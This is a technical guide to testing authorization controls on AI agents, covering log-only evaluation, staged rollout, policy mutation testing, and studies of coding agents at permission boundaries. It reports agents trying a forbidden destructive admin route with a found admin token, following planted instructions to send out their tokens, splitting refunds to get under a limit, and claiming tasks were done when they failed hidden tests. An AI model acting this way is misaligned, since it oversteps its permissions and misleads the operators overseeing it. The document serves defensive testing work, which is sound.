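Kanno (2025), in *Confirm policy determination results in LOG_ONLY mode of Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Policy*, tested log-only mode on the preview with a refund limit of $1,000. Refunds of $500 and $2,000 both went through, and the gateway's application log recorded both as successes. The policy's denial of the $2,000 refund appeared only in the trace, so an operator who hasn't turned on tracing could run a log-only test without seeing any denials.

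Even the trace didn't identify the rule. It recorded the decision as "DENY" and the mode as "LOG_ONLY", but its list of deciding policies was empty because the engine had denied the refund when no policy permitted it. A rule with the wrong tool name could produce the same entry.

An engine-wide LOG_ONLY mode suits a new deployment that has no policy protecting it yet. The retailer can't use it to try the $60 limit without suspending the $100 limit. AWS's *Test a policy in LOG_ONLY mode* describes a setting, added later, for individual policies. The engine evaluates both ACTIVE and LOG_ONLY policies on every request, but only the ACTIVE ones count towards the decision, so the $100 limit can stay in force while the $60 limit is tested. Setting the whole engine to LOG_ONLY overrides the individual settings, and even ACTIVE policies then block nothing.

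The way ACTIVE policies combine affects how the retailer should write its candidate. The engine refuses any request that no policy permits (default-deny), and a policy that forbids a request overrides any that permit it (forbid-wins). If the retailer writes the candidate as "permit unapproved refunds up to $60", the engine will never report a changed decision, because the existing policy still permits refunds up to $100. The retailer might conclude that the lower limit is harmless, replace the old policy and find the gateway turning away customers. It has to write the candidate as "forbid unapproved refunds over $60" to see the effect in advance.

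Results appear in the traces and as counts in CloudWatch, AWS's monitoring service.

| Metric | What it counts | What a zero may hide |
|---|---|---|
| LogOnlyMatches | Requests on which the candidate rule fired | A mistake that stops the rule from ever matching |
| LogOnlyDecisionFlips | Requests whose decision the candidate would have changed | A narrower "permit" beside a broader one |
| LogOnlyEvalIncomplete | Requests that the engine evaluated only in part | A log-only run that received no traffic |

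AWS treats the second count as the main signal for promoting a policy, since a sustained zero means that the policy won't block current traffic. But the count also stays at zero if a typo keeps the policy from matching anything. The retailer should therefore send a few test requests that the policy ought to match and check that the first count rises.

The engine also tests each candidate with the ACTIVE policies but without the other candidates. Suppose the retailer drafts two candidates, a "permit" that lets the agent issue store credit, which no policy now allows, and a "forbid" that blocks amounts over $50. In a month with 80 requests for store credit, 15 of them over $50, the test of the "permit" would show 80 changed decisions. The test of the "forbid" would show none, because default-deny already blocks those requests. If enforced together, the two policies would allow 65 of the 80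 requests.

Log-only evaluation helps the operator choose a threshold for AgentCore rules that depend on a score, such as a classifier's confidence that a message contains violent content. AWS suggests starting at a plausible value such as 0.7, collecting scores for days or weeks, comparing them with human labels and then setting the final threshold. But AWS describes the score metric both as covering every request and as covering only requests that matched the rule. If it covers only matches, the operator won't see any scores below a trial threshold of 0.7, so the operator should check which requests the metric covers and start with a low threshold if necessary.

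### Working out the effect of a $60 limit

The retailer runs its "forbid" rule in LOG_ONLY mode for a month in which the agent requests 3,000 refunds. The current policy allows 2,900 of them. Of these, 200 are over $100 and have a supervisor's approval, so the new rule would allow them too. The other 2,700 are for $100 or less, and the new rule would deny the 240 that are over $60 and have no approval.

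| | New rule allows | New rule denies | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current policy allows | 2,660 | 240 | 2,900 |
| Current policy denies | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Total | 2,660 | 340 | 3,000 |

AgentCore would report 240 changed decisions, but it can't determine whether the changes are improvements. To find out, reviewers read the chat behind each of the 240 refunds. They find 12 that the retailer should not have made, for example because the customer never returned the item. The other 228 were legitimate, so 95% of the new denials would block legitimate refunds. Those 228 make up 7.9% of all refunds the current policy allows.

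The retailer can compare the work the rule adds with the money it could save. If a supervisor spends three minutes on every denied refund, the rule adds 12 hours of work a month. The 12 bad refunds were worth at most $100 each, so the rule could save at most $1,200, and only if the supervisors recognized all 12.

However, nobody has reviewed the 2,660 refunds that both policies allow, so the new rule might catch 12 of 15 bad refunds or 12 of 200. The 100 refunds that both policies deny could also include mistakes. Comparing two policies exposes only the cases on which they differ, which here are 240 refunds, so it misses any error they share.

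The disagreements can still suggest a better rule. If 10 of the 12 bad refunds were second refunds on the same order, the retailer could require approval only for second refunds over $60. A replay of the same month might show 30 new denials, 10 of them correct, which is one in three instead of one in twenty. But the retailer designed the rule around these refunds, so the ratio may be worse in another month. It should run the new rule on fresh traffic before relying on that figure.

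A mathematical proof that a policy is always enforced does not show how the policy would affect customers. On December 1, 2026, AWS previewed AWS Greenlight, which uses automated reasoning to prove that an agent's actions stay within set rules. *AWS greenlights autonomous AI agents to take control* (Wheatley, 2026) reports AWS's claim that companies will have to test each rule only once. But a proof that the gateway never allows an unapproved refund over $60 would still hold if that rule inconvenienced 228 customers a month.

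### What happens after the first denial

Suppose a rule limits each refund to $60 and a customer is owed $80. In the log-only run, the refund goes through and the chat ends. If the rule were enforced, the agent would receive a denial and might then ask a supervisor, offer store credit, give up, or issue separate refunds of $50 and $30, which are each within the limit. Neither the log-only trace nor a replay shows how the agent would respond, because the agent never receives a denial in either.

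A log-only run therefore shows what would have happened with the rule in force, but only up to the first denial logged in a chat. Until then, the agent has received the same messages and results as it would have under the rule. Everything logged after that comes from a chat in which the refund succeeded.

The error is easy to calculate for a rule that keeps a running total. Suppose the candidate policy limits unapproved refunds on one order to a total of $60, and the agent requests $40, $30 and $15.

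| Request | Total and answer in the log-only run | Total and answer with enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| $40 | $40, allow | $40, allow |
| $30 | $70, deny | $70, deny |
| $15 | $85, deny | $55, allow |

The log-only run records two denials. Enforcement would have produced only one, because it would have blocked the $30 refund, which then would not have counted towards the total. The same problem can affect rate limits and rules about sequences of actions. AWS has added both to AgentCore, according to AInauten's *Control agent behaviors and cost beyond a single action*.

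The retailer should therefore count the first expected denial in each chat separately from any later ones. Even the count of first denials can be wrong if one chat affects another. Under enforcement, a customer who is refused an $80 refund in the morning may start a new chat in the afternoon. The log-only run has no record of that second chat because it didn't block the refund.

### Runs with and without enforcement

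Finding out what agents do after a denial requires denying some of their actions. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* tests this by running agents on the same tasks with and without enforcement by FORGE, the paper's control. One comparison uses simulated customers of an airline and a retailer. Three models each attempted 50 airline tasks and 114 retail tasks four times per condition, for 1,968 runs per condition. The agents' instructions included the written policy in both conditions, and only the enforcement changed.

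Average success rose from 74.7% to 81.5% on the airline tasks and from 86.3% to 87.4% on the retail tasks. The paper then separates the task-model pairs where FORGE denied at least one call during the four enforced runs from those where it denied none.

| Combinations of task and model | Number | Success without enforcement | Success with enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline, at least one denial | 33 | 38.6% | 69.7% |
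| Airline, no denials | 117 | 84.8% | 84.8% |
| Retail, at least one denial | 72 | 74.0% | 82.3% |
| Retail, no denials | 270 | 89.5% | 88.8% |

The overall comparison measures the effect of enforcement after the agents have reacted to it, which a log-only run can't do. The division into groups shows that the improvement occurred where FORGE intervened, which makes it more likely that the denials caused it. FORGE denied 246 calls in 199 runs, and 160 of those runs still succeeded. A log-only run would have recorded many of the same forbidden calls, but not the agents' recoveries after a denial.

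At least 47 of the 246 denials, about a fifth, came after an earlier denial in the same run. A log-only run is worst at predicting these denials.

The table has some weaknesses as evidence. FORGE explains each denial to the agent, so some of the improvement may come from the explanation rather than the block. The paper sorted the combinations by their enforced runs alone, so an agent in a "no denials" group may have broken a rule in an unenforced run. The success score also covers only part of the policy. In 17 unenforced retail runs, the agent looked up products before verifying the customer's identity, which the policy forbids, and 13 of those runs received full marks.

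A second experiment used AgentDojo, a set of tasks for testing agents against text planted to misdirect them. With a policy that checks where the values in each call came from, agents completed 62.5% of tasks that contained no attack, down from 83.7% without the policy. They succeeded in only 36 of the 151 attack-free runs that included a denial, or 24%, compared with 80% after a denial in the customer-service experiment. A log-only trace would have listed the denials in both experiments without showing how often agents would recover from them.

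The paper's third experiment comes closest to a case where log-only evaluation would have been enough. Agents answered questions about drug side effects, and the policy required approval before any query to a US government drug database. Without enforcement, the agents made 40 unapproved queries in 15 runs. With enforcement, FORGE blocked 40 queries, and each time the agents obtained approval and tried again. A log-only count would have matched the number of blocked queries, but it would not have shown that enforcement increased the average run time from 59.4 to 67.3 seconds.

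### What a replay can test

The same paper replays 998 recorded authorization calls from 128 sessions, but only to measure speed. The test program sent the calls to the policy engine 100 times, in five trials at each of six load levels, and the engine handled about 24,000 calls a second. At that rate, the retailer could replay a month's 40,000 attempts in under two seconds.

This test doesn't show whether the answers were correct. The researchers evaluated every call against one fixed history of events and left out the agents, the tools and any updates to the history. To test a policy, the retailer would have to restore the order's refund total to what it was before each request, which takes much longer than the evaluation.

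Another experiment in the paper shows how a policy can pass a test on recorded decisions and still be wrong. A language model translated the airline's written policy into formal rules ten times. Researchers recorded agents working without enforcement, had a language model judge each decision, and revised each translation until its decisions matched the judge's or they had attributed any remaining disagreement to a labeling error. They then enforced the ten policies on three new tasks. The policies' average success rates ranged from 53.3% to 100%, and only three reached 100%.

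In the final five translations, seven of the eight failures came from one task, in which the policy blocked a cancellation that the airline allows. The judge had labeled all three cancellation attempts in the recording as violations, so a rule that denied every cancellation would have matched those labels.

The retailer's replay can fail in the same way. If its log contains no approved refunds over $500, a rule that denies all refunds over $500 will show no disagreements. Before trusting a replay, the tester should check that the recorded requests include some the rule should allow and some it should deny. If either kind is missing, the tester has to write those requests by hand.

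### Comparing what was granted with what was used

A tester can also use the log to find permissions that an agent has but doesn't use, by comparing everything its policies and credentials allow with everything it did over a period such as 90 days. Each agent needs its own identity for this, because a shared login mixes different agents' activity. According to ITPro's *Trust and security top of mind*, a new AWS service will give every agent and sub-agent a verifiable identity.

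For the retailer's support agent, the comparison might look like this:

| Permission | Use in 90 days | Possible response |
|---|---|---|
| Look up any customer's orders | Only the current customer's orders | Limit lookups to the current customer |
| Refund up to $100 without approval | Refunds of up to $100 | Keep |
| Send money to a new bank account | None | Remove, since no support task requires it |
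| Refund a whole product line during a safety recall | None | Keep, but require approval |

The excess permission in the first row is the easiest to miss. The agent uses order lookup every day, so a list of unused tools would not include it. The permission covers more orders than the agent needs, and the tester can find this only by comparing the calls' arguments with the permission's limits.

The last two rows have the same usage but need different treatment. A permission may go unused because the agent doesn't need it or because the occasion hasn't arisen. If a task comes up at random about once every three months, there is a 72% chance that it won't occur in a given month and a 37% chance that it won't in 90 days. Removing the recall permission after a quiet quarter would leave the agent unable to help when customers need it most. Someone who knows the business has to decide which unused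 permissions the agent will need.

An agent may use access it doesn't need. For example, it may read a whole customer file when it needs only the delivery date, because the tool that reads the file is first on its list. The usage figures also omit any payment that bypassed the gateway, so the tester should check the payment ledger before removing any permissions.

Log-only evaluation makes it safer to remove an unused permission. The retailer adds a rule that forbids the action, keeps the rule in LOG_ONLY mode and reviews every match. A match means the agent attempted the action, and the chat will usually show whether it had a good reason. If a quarter passes with no matches and nobody can name a task that requires the permission, the retailer can enforce the rule.

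### Enforcing the rule in stages

Enforcement should begin where a false deny does little harm. If the retailer also has an agent that helps staff process returns, it can enforce the $60 rule there first, because an employee who meets a false deny can report it and finish the job by hand. But if a rule closes a serious gap, the retailer should start with the agent that can do the most damage, because a false allow then does more harm than a false deny.

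For the customer-facing agent, the harness can randomly assign 5% of chats to a group in which the rule applies. It should assign whole chats rather than single calls, or the limit could change halfway through a conversation. The other 95% continue under the old limit, with the new rule in log-only mode. Because assignment is random, the retailer can attribute a reliable difference between the groups to the rule. That difference includes the effects of what agents and customers do after a denial, which the log-only run could not capture.

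Based on the log-only month, the retailer can expect about 12 new denials a month in the 5% group. It should watch for several kinds of departure from that prediction.

| What to watch | Warning sign |
|---|---|
| New denials | Far more than 12, which suggests that agents are repeating their requests |
| Refunds just under the limit | More refunds of $50 to $60, or several on one order |
| Other ways to pay | More store credit, or refunds in the ledger that never passed the gateway |
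| Unfinished chats | A higher share than in the comparison group |
| Supervisors' approvals | A growing queue, or approvals within seconds of the request |

The second and third signs matter most for security because they can reveal agents getting around the limit even when the denial count looks fine. If the results are good, the retailer can extend the rule to 25% of chats and then to all of them. Each stage should last long enough to include busy and quiet days, and the log should record which policy version applied to each chat.

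Before it starts, the retailer should decide what would make it revert, because people who have worked on a rule for weeks will find reasons to keep it. It might revert if customers wait more than an hour for a supervisor, or if the share of unfinished chats is five percentage points higher than in the comparison group and both groups are large enough for the difference to be reliable.

In AgentCore, the retailer can revert by switching that one policy from ACTIVE back to LOG_ONLY. The change takes effect within a few seconds, and AgentCore continues to log what the policy would have done. Switching the whole engine to LOG_ONLY under pressure would be a bad mistake, because it would also stop enforcing the $100 limit.

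Reverting is the right response to false denies. If the agent has instead found a way around the rule, relaxing the rule won't help, and the retailer should stop the agent. Delta Air Lines has built a switch that can block an agent's traffic within seconds if its evaluation scores cross a threshold, according to MarketBeat's *Amazon.com Unveils AI Agent Database Tools and Ops Agent at AWS re:Invent*. In either case, the retailer must review the refunds that the rule denied while it was active and pay the legitimate ones.

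## Provoking forbidden attempts when real ones are rare

A log-only run and a staged rollout test a control only on the requests that happen to arrive. The retailer forbids its agent from sending money to a new bank account, but the agent never tried to in 90 days, so the log doesn't show whether the gateway would have stopped it. Another quarter without an attempt wouldn't show this either, so the retailer has to cause some forbidden attempts itself.

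A tester can send forbidden requests straight to the enforcement point, with no agent involved, and check that the control denies them. This is quick and repeatable, but it covers only the requests the tester thought of and doesn't measure how often the agent will try them. Alternatively, the tester can give the agent a task in which a forbidden route is tempting, then record what the agent attempts and how the control responds. This can test both the agent and the control, but it tests the control only if the agent tries the forbidden route.

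### Requests on either side of a rule

For direct tests, the most useful requests lie just inside and just outside each rule.

| Rule | The control should allow | The control should deny |
|---|---|---|
| Refunds over $100 need prior approval | $100.00 without approval | $100.01 without approval |
| The approval must be for the same order | $180 with an approval for that order | $180 with an approval for another order |
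| Refunds only on the current customer's orders | The customer's own order | The next order number, which belongs to someone else |
| Email only to the address on file | That address | That address with one letter changed |
| No email after reading card details in the same chat | Email first, then card details | Card details first, then email |

The one-cent difference in the first row exposes two faults that a test with $50 and $500 would miss. A gateway that rounds amounts to whole dollars will let $100.01 through, and one written with "at least" instead of "over" will deny $100.00.

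The tester should write down each expected answer before sending the request, based on the written policy rather than the deployed rules. Otherwise the test would treat any error in the deployed rules as correct. After each denial, the tester should also check that the right rule produced it and that the payment ledger shows no refund.

In *Permission Denied*, Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) ran similar checks on the restricted machines where they tested coding agents. Before each run, direct probes tried every forbidden operation. Adversarial probes tried ways around the restrictions, such as a nested shell or an unusual network port. Enablement probes confirmed that permitted operations still worked, which exposes a control that denies everything. If a required probe failed, the researchers discarded the machine and started a new one. The retailer needs all three kinds of probe.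 Its adversarial probe would try to contact the payment service from the agent's machine without going through the gateway.

### How much of the policy the tests reach

With dozens of rules, it is easy to forget one. Martin, Xie and Yu (2006), in *Defining and Measuring Policy Coverage in Testing Access Control Policies*, proposed ways to measure what a set of test requests has left out. They worked with XACML, a standard language for access policies. Two of their measures are:

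rule coverage = (rules that apply to at least one test request) / (all rules)

condition coverage = (true and false outcomes that the tests produce) / (2 × number of conditions)

Tests can't reveal an error in a rule that no test request reaches. Martin and colleagues found that 11 existing test requests for a conference reviewing system never reached 4 of its 15 rules, including one that allowed the committee chair to read papers.

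Condition coverage counts both the true and false outcomes of each condition because a faulty condition can produce either one wrongly. In a standard XACML test suite, the tests for 172 of 234 policies reached every rule but produced only half of the condition outcomes, often because a policy had only one test request. Similarly, if the retailer tested only an unapproved $180 refund, the test would show that the approval rule can deny a refund, but not whether it also wrongly denies small refunds.

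### Breaking a rule on purpose

Tests with full coverage can still miss a fault. Mutation testing checks whether they would notice one. The tester makes a mutant, which is a copy of the policy with one deliberate error, and runs the tests on it. If any answer differs from the original policy's answer, the tests have "killed" the mutant. A surviving mutant points to a missing test.

Suppose the retailer tests only two unapproved refunds, one of $50 and one of $500. The approval rule's condition is true for one and false for the other. The table shows which mutants these tests kill, and how that changes when the retailer adds unapproved refunds of $100.00 and $100.01 and an approved refund of $500.

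| Deliberate error | Two tests | Five tests |
|---|---|---|
| The rule allows what it should deny | Killed | Killed |
| "Over $100" becomes "$100 or more" | Survives | Killed by $100.00 |
| The limit becomes $400 | Survives | Killed by $100.01 |
| The rule ignores approvals | Survives | Killed by the approved $500 |
| A new rule lets the agent issue gift cards | Survives | Survives |

*A Fault Model and Mutation Testing of Access Control Policies* (Martin and Xie, 2007) defines 11 kinds of error to insert deliberately into a policy. Some make a rule apply to every request or to none, one swaps "permit" and "deny", and others change how the policy resolves conflicts between rules. On the conference policy, 50 random requests exposed none of the 82 faulty versions, because none of the requests matched any rule. A set of 15 requests, each aimed at one rule, exposed 79.

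In the same experiment, the random and the targeted requests both reached every rule in four other policies but killed only 44% to 52% of the mutants. Some of the survivors may have been impossible to kill, because a change such as deleting a duplicate rule doesn't affect any decision. But in 2006, Martin and colleagues found that a smaller test set with the same coverage can miss mutants that could be killed. When they cut 1,000 random requests to 10 without reducing coverage, the share of mutants killed fell from 80% to 57%. A retailer that trims its tests to save time should therefore check the shorter set against mutants as well as coverage.

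The gift-card mutant survives because the retailer's tests come from its written rules, and no rule mentions gift cards. *Text2NGAC* (2026), which uses language models to extract access policies from text, had the same problem. Its tests came from the policy's sentences, so they couldn't detect a random extra permission that no sentence described. *Text2NGAC* found this gap only by deliberately injecting such errors. *Mutation Analysis for Security* (2013) includes a mutation that adds a new rule, to test how the control handles requests that no rule covers. For the retailer, this means listing every operation its tools can perform and requesting some that the policy never mentions, all of which the control should deny by default.

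The retailer should run mutants in a copy of the policy engine, because breaking a live rule would leave customers' money unprotected. Mutants check only the policy and its tests. Martin and colleagues assume that the software applying the policy works correctly, but the retailer can't assume that about its gateway. Once the tests kill enough mutants in the copy, the retailer should send the same requests through the deployed gateway.

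### Four coding agents at four boundaries

Direct requests can't show whether an agent would ever try the forbidden route. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, Dhuri (2026) built tasks that tempt coding agents to try it, in order to test whether a rules file works as a control. A rules file is a page of instructions that a team leaves in its code repository for agents to read. Dhuri deposited the hypotheses, tasks and analysis code in an online archive the day before the main run, but the tasks and code became public only after the run.

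Claude Code, Codex CLI, Gemini CLI, and OpenCode with a DeepSeek model did ordinary coding tasks under three conditions: with no file, with a 278-word rules file, or with a neutral file of about the same length and no checkable rules. All except Gemini CLI, for which Dhuri's prepaid credit had run out, were also tested at four boundaries. At each boundary, the three agents each worked once per condition in each of five small repositories, for a total of 15 runs per condition. For these runs, the rules file also included a rule about the boundary being tested.

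For three of the boundaries, Dhuri built a gate between the agent and a mock service. The gate compared each request with a fixed list of forbidden routes, then blocked and logged any match. No model was involved in the decision. The agents' own permission prompts were off, so the study doesn't show what the prompts would have stopped.

This table gives the number of runs in which an agent attempted the forbidden action:

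| Boundary | Temptation | No file, with gate | Rules file, with gate | Neutral file, no gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refused endpoint | The approved route fails, but an old route marked "do not use" would work | 1 of 15 | 0 of 15 | 1 of 15 |
| Destructive shortcut | The agent's token doesn't work, but a powerful one and a destructive admin route are at hand | 0 of 15 | 1 of 15 | 3 of 15 |
| Planted instruction | Text in the task tells the agent to post its token to another address | 2 of 15 | 1 of 15 | 3 of 15 |
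| Planted package (no gate in any condition) | A file recommends an invented package that the task doesn't need | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 | 1 of 15 |

Agents attempted forbidden requests in 5 of 90 steps with the gate in place. OpenCode accounted for all five steps, and the gate blocked all 11 of its forbidden requests. Without a gate, forbidden requests reached the service in 7 of 45 runs, six with OpenCode and one with Codex CLI. The service itself rejected the request in three of those seven runs.

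Dhuri took these results from records the agents couldn't change: the gate's log, the service's log and the final state of the code. Hidden tests, which the agents couldn't read, measured the coding work. Dhuri treated an agent's closing message only as a claim, since it could be wrong. On the ordinary coding tasks, Codex CLI with the rules file reported in 11 of its 36 steps that it had completed the task, although its code passed fewer than half of the hidden tests. Its own tests had passed, so it wasn't necessarily lying. It had applied one of the file's rules more strictly than the hidden tests allowed, and its final score was 67.7%, compared with 99.0% without the file. Every other agent's score changed by less than 2.5 percentage points.

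### Seven denials that the service never recorded

Seven of the 11 blocked requests came from one run with the rules file. OpenCode's task token didn't work, and the documentation described an admin route that would clear a calendar. OpenCode tried that route seven times with four request methods, and the gate denied every attempt, including one that used an admin token OpenCode had found in a backup file.

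The requests never reached the service, so its log contains none of this. A tester with only that log would have concluded that the agent respected the boundary. Counting denials would have produced seven incidents, when one agent had kept trying. It is better to report the number of runs with an attempt and the number of requests separately.

The gate blocked every request on its list, but the list covered forbidden routes and not borrowed credentials. In all five of OpenCode's runs at this boundary without the rules file, the gate therefore let the agent use a powerful token it had found to reach the service. With the rules file, which forbade using such credentials, no found token reached the service in five runs, and the gate blocked the agent's one attempt. This hints that the file changed the agent's behavior, although Dhuri rightly considers five runs too few to prove it.

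### The comparison that a script error removed

Dhuri planned to run the no-file and rules-file conditions with and without the gate at the three gated boundaries. The runs without the gate would have shown whether the file alone kept agents from crossing. But the script ran both conditions only with the gate, and Dhuri found the error 18 days after the run ended. No forbidden request reached the service in those conditions, but the gate guaranteed that, so the result doesn't show whether the file had any effect.

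The neutral-file runs can't supply what is missing, because they differed from the others in both the file and the gate. Their higher rate of 7 in 45 could be due to either difference or to chance. The gate's refusal also identified it as a gate, which may have led some agents to stop and others to keep trying. In one repository, the gate removed the planted instruction before the agent could read it.

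The remaining attempts, those behind the gate, occurred in 3 of 45 runs without the file and 2 of 45 with it. Five attempts can't be split more evenly between two groups, so this is what chance would produce if the file made no difference. The result is also compatible with a real difference, since a standard 95% interval, treating the runs as independent, ranges from a 14 percentage point decrease in the attempt rate with the file to a 9 point increase.

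### How many tasks it takes to see one attempt

If each task has the same probability p of producing an attempt, and tasks are independent, the chance of seeing none in n tasks is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of at least one attempt, the tester needs:

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

Dhuri's pooled rate of 5 in 90 gives n ≥ 52.4, or 53 tasks. The number depends heavily on the rate.

| Chance of an attempt per task | Tasks needed |
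|---|---|
| 1 in 6 (OpenCode, 5 of 30) | 17 |
| 1 in 18 (all three agents, 5 of 90) | 53 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |

The figure of 53 tasks is optimistic because the three agents made attempts at such different rates. Suppose the retailer uses one of them, chosen at random, and the two that made no attempts in the test would never make any. Then 53 tasks give only about a 33% chance of seeing an attempt, because two of the three possible choices are agents that never make one. The pooled rate applies only to a tester who runs the same mixture of agents.

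An agent may also make forbidden attempts even if a test records none. Claude Code made none in 30 gated steps, which is still compatible with a true rate of nearly 10%.

Repeating a task also adds less information than running a new one. OpenCode followed the planted instruction in one repository under all three conditions. With fifty-three runs in that repository, the retailer would probably see many attempts but learn little about any other task. The retailer should vary the tasks and count how many different tasks led to an attempt.

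The retailer would need to run about 900 tasks to collect 50 forbidden attempts at the pooled rate, while a direct test can send 50 forbidden requests in seconds. It therefore makes sense to test the control mostly with direct requests and to use tempting tasks to discover requests that nobody thought to send.

### When the usual method is forbidden

A tester can also raise the rate of attempts by choosing tasks whose usual solution the control blocks. *Permission Denied* provides the evidence, although it wasn't designed to test compliance. The study scores agents on whether they finish the task and what it costs, and "policy-graded" in its subtitle refers to three levels of strictness.

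Davidovich and colleagues tested 12 models, each with its own harness, on the 89 command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1 at three permission levels. The most permissive level gave the agent full administrator rights and an open network. The middle level removed the administrator rights. The strictest level also limited the network to 205 listed domains plus the agent's own provider, and made most of the file system read-only. Each agent attempted each task three times per level, for 9,612 trials in all.

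Under the strictest policy, every agent's success rate fell, by between 7.1 and 18.3 percentage points, and its average cost per task rose by 16% to 167%. The policy made seven tasks impossible. On the other 82, success fell from 72.5% to 65.1%, while the share of runs that ended early rose only from 2.4% to 2.7%. Agents that met a restriction usually kept working until they ran out of time or produced a wrong solution.

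The researchers could count blocked actions reliably in 2,051 of the 3,204 strictest-level trials. They left out the rest because the records were shortened and might be missing blocked actions. About a third of the 2,051 trials contained at least one blocked action, and the share varied by task.

| Task under the strictest policy | Trials with a blocked action |
|---|---|
| The benchmark's own solution still works | 14.4% |
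| Only a different solution works | 51.6% |
| No solution works | 67.8% |

These rates are much higher than Dhuri's 5 in 90, but they measure something different. Nobody told the agents about the policy, and when it blocked them they saw only ordinary system errors. A blocked download was usually an innocent mistake, while OpenCode's calls to the admin route went against instructions. The counts of blocked actions also include many repeats. An estimated 62% of network denials were repeat requests to a destination already blocked in the same trial, and some of those came from installation software that retries automatically.

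An innocent attempt tests the enforcement point as well as a deliberate one does. To get more innocent attempts, the retailer can run the usual solution to each task under the policy and pick the tasks where it fails. A good test would be a customer who is owed $180 when no supervisor is available. The agent has a legitimate goal but can't issue the full refund without a supervisor, and two $90 refunds would get around the limit.

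The retailer can't use *Permission Denied* to estimate how many forbidden actions get through. Davidovich and colleagues state that they measured the drawbacks of the restrictions, not their effectiveness as security.

### What a replica can show

Both studies ran in replicas, where a failure harms nobody. How well a result applies to the live system depends on which parts of that system the replica copies.

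| Result in the replica | Carries over if the live system has |
|---|---|
| The gateway denies a $100.01 refund | The same gateway software and policy, and the same facts about the order |
| A script can't reach the payment service | The same network rules, and no payment key left in a settings file |
| The agent doesn't attempt a forbidden refund | The same model, instructions, tools and memory, and customers who behave similarly |

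The last row is the hardest to satisfy. Dhuri's repositories each had a main file of 57 to 123 lines, and the agents had no memory between steps. The agents could also find signs of a test, and an agent that recognizes a test may behave differently with real customers. OpenCode listed the programs running in its container in three runs, and in one of these it could see the gate. Two of the three are among the five runs with blocked attempts.

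Even the model may differ from the one the tester intended. Dhuri planned to run Codex CLI with one model but left out a setting, and found from the tool's session files that a different model had run. In *Permission Denied*, the provider's safety system rerouted 29.9% of the requests meant for Claude Fable 5 to Claude Opus 4.8. The retailer should record which model answered each request in both the replica and the live system, and compare the records.

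### Testing the live system without doing harm

Some faults exist only in the live system, such as an outdated policy on one of several gateways. The retailer can test for them safely by sending requests that would do no damage even if the control allowed them.

The retailer can set up two test customers with its own payment cards and mailboxes. If the gateway wrongly allows a $100.01 refund, the money goes back to the retailer. The retailer can use the second test customer's order to test whether the agent can reach another customer's order, and it can create a record that nobody needs to test a rule against deleting records. A low spending limit on the test cards' refunds would cap the loss if a test program mistakenly sent thousands of requests. The payment provider has to enforce that limit, because a limit in the gateway could hide the fault.

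The gateway should handle these test requests as it handles real ones, just as it does the hourly refunds that check the recorder, so the tester keeps a separate list of their call identifiers. Staff who respond to alarms can check that list, and analysts can use it to remove the tests from the monthly counts, where they would otherwise look like a rise in attacks.

Direct tests take little enough effort to run daily and after every change to the policy or the gateway. If the gateway allows a request that it should deny, the retailer should stop the tests and treat the result as a real incident, because the same request from the agent would also have succeeded.

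Tempting tasks carry more risk because the tester doesn't control what the agent does next. An employee can play the customer who is owed $180, but the live agent can still look up real customers' orders. The retailer should run each task in the replica first, then have someone who can stop the agent immediately watch the live chat. It could also restrict the agent to the two test customers during the chat, which would protect everyone else but leave the agent's normal, wider access untested.

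The test setup can also expose secrets. Dhuri's harness accidentally left the keys for four AI providers where every agent could read them, and one run printed them all. No agent used another provider's key, and Dhuri later revoked all four. Before a live test, the retailer should search the agent's machine for working keys that the agent doesn't need, and remove them from both the test and the normal deployment.

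## Estimating how often the control is wrong

To estimate how often the gateway errs on the 40,000 requests that arrive in a month of real chats, the retailer has to sample recorded requests, decide which ones were authorized, and compare those judgments with the gateway's decisions. A direct test can't provide this estimate because it only shows whether the gateway denies one particular forbidden request.

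### Labeling recorded actions

A reviewer labels each sampled request "authorized", "unauthorized" or "undecidable". A program can apply structural rules such as the $100 limit, but people have to judge whether a refund was what the customer asked for. Reviewers should know the policy well and not have built the agent or the gateway, because people tend to be lenient with their own work.

Reviewers need the policy version in force at the time, the customer's messages, the arguments of the call, any approvals and the state of the order at that moment. They should not know what the gateway decided, or they may look for reasons why it was right. The completion and effect records should also be hidden from them, because a record of a refund reaching the customer's card shows that the request was not blocked. The retailer should also mix allowed and denied requests in one batch.

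Two reviewers should label each request without consulting each other. Suppose each marks 10 of 1,000 requests as unauthorized, but only 5 requests are on both lists. They agree on 990 of the 1,000 labels, or 99%, yet they disagree about 10 of the 15 requests that at least one of them considered unauthorized. Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement that would occur by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

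Chance alone would produce 98.02% agreement here, so κ is about 0.49. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

Disputed labels can greatly change a measured error rate. *SteerBench-Work* (Serdar and Mertayak, 2026) tested whether language models in 30 configurations would allow or hold actions in 106 workplace scenarios. By the benchmark's own labels, the models wrongly held 28.1% of authorized actions and wrongly allowed 1.0% of unauthorized ones. The majority view of three other raters matched 87.7% of those labels. When the same answers were scored against the raters' majority view, the false-deny rate rose to 41.1% and the false-allow rate fell to 0.36%.

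A language model can label far more requests than people can, but people need to check its labels. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) used a classifier to estimate how many of the security rules in Claude Code's instruction files have a matching built-in control, and the estimate was 16.6%. Two people then labeled a sample of 180 rules without seeing the classifier's labels or each other's, and under the strict standard the estimate fell to 4.4%. They confirmed only 35% of the classifier's matches.

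A second model is a poor substitute for these people because it may make the same mistakes. In *We Fixed the Scorer First* (2026), a study of AI code review, a second model agreed with all 40 labels it checked. The study treats this as agreement between models, not verification. Forty agreements are also compatible with a true disagreement rate of up to about 7%.

The retailer should put undecidable requests in a separate group and calculate each result twice, once treating them all as authorized and once treating them all as unauthorized. If 20 of 2,000 sampled requests are undecidable and the rest are authorized, the share of unauthorized requests in the sample is between 0% and 1%.

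### Two error rates and their denominators

False allows and false denies have different denominators:

false-allow rate = (unauthorized attempts allowed) / (all unauthorized attempts)

false-deny rate = (authorized attempts denied) / (all authorized attempts)

Suppose reviewers read all of the month's 1,000 denials and find that 100 were mistakes. That is 10% of denials, the figure a supervisor who handles denials will care about. A customer will care more about the false-deny rate, which the retailer calculates by dividing the 100 mistakes by roughly 39,100 authorized requests, giving about 0.26%.

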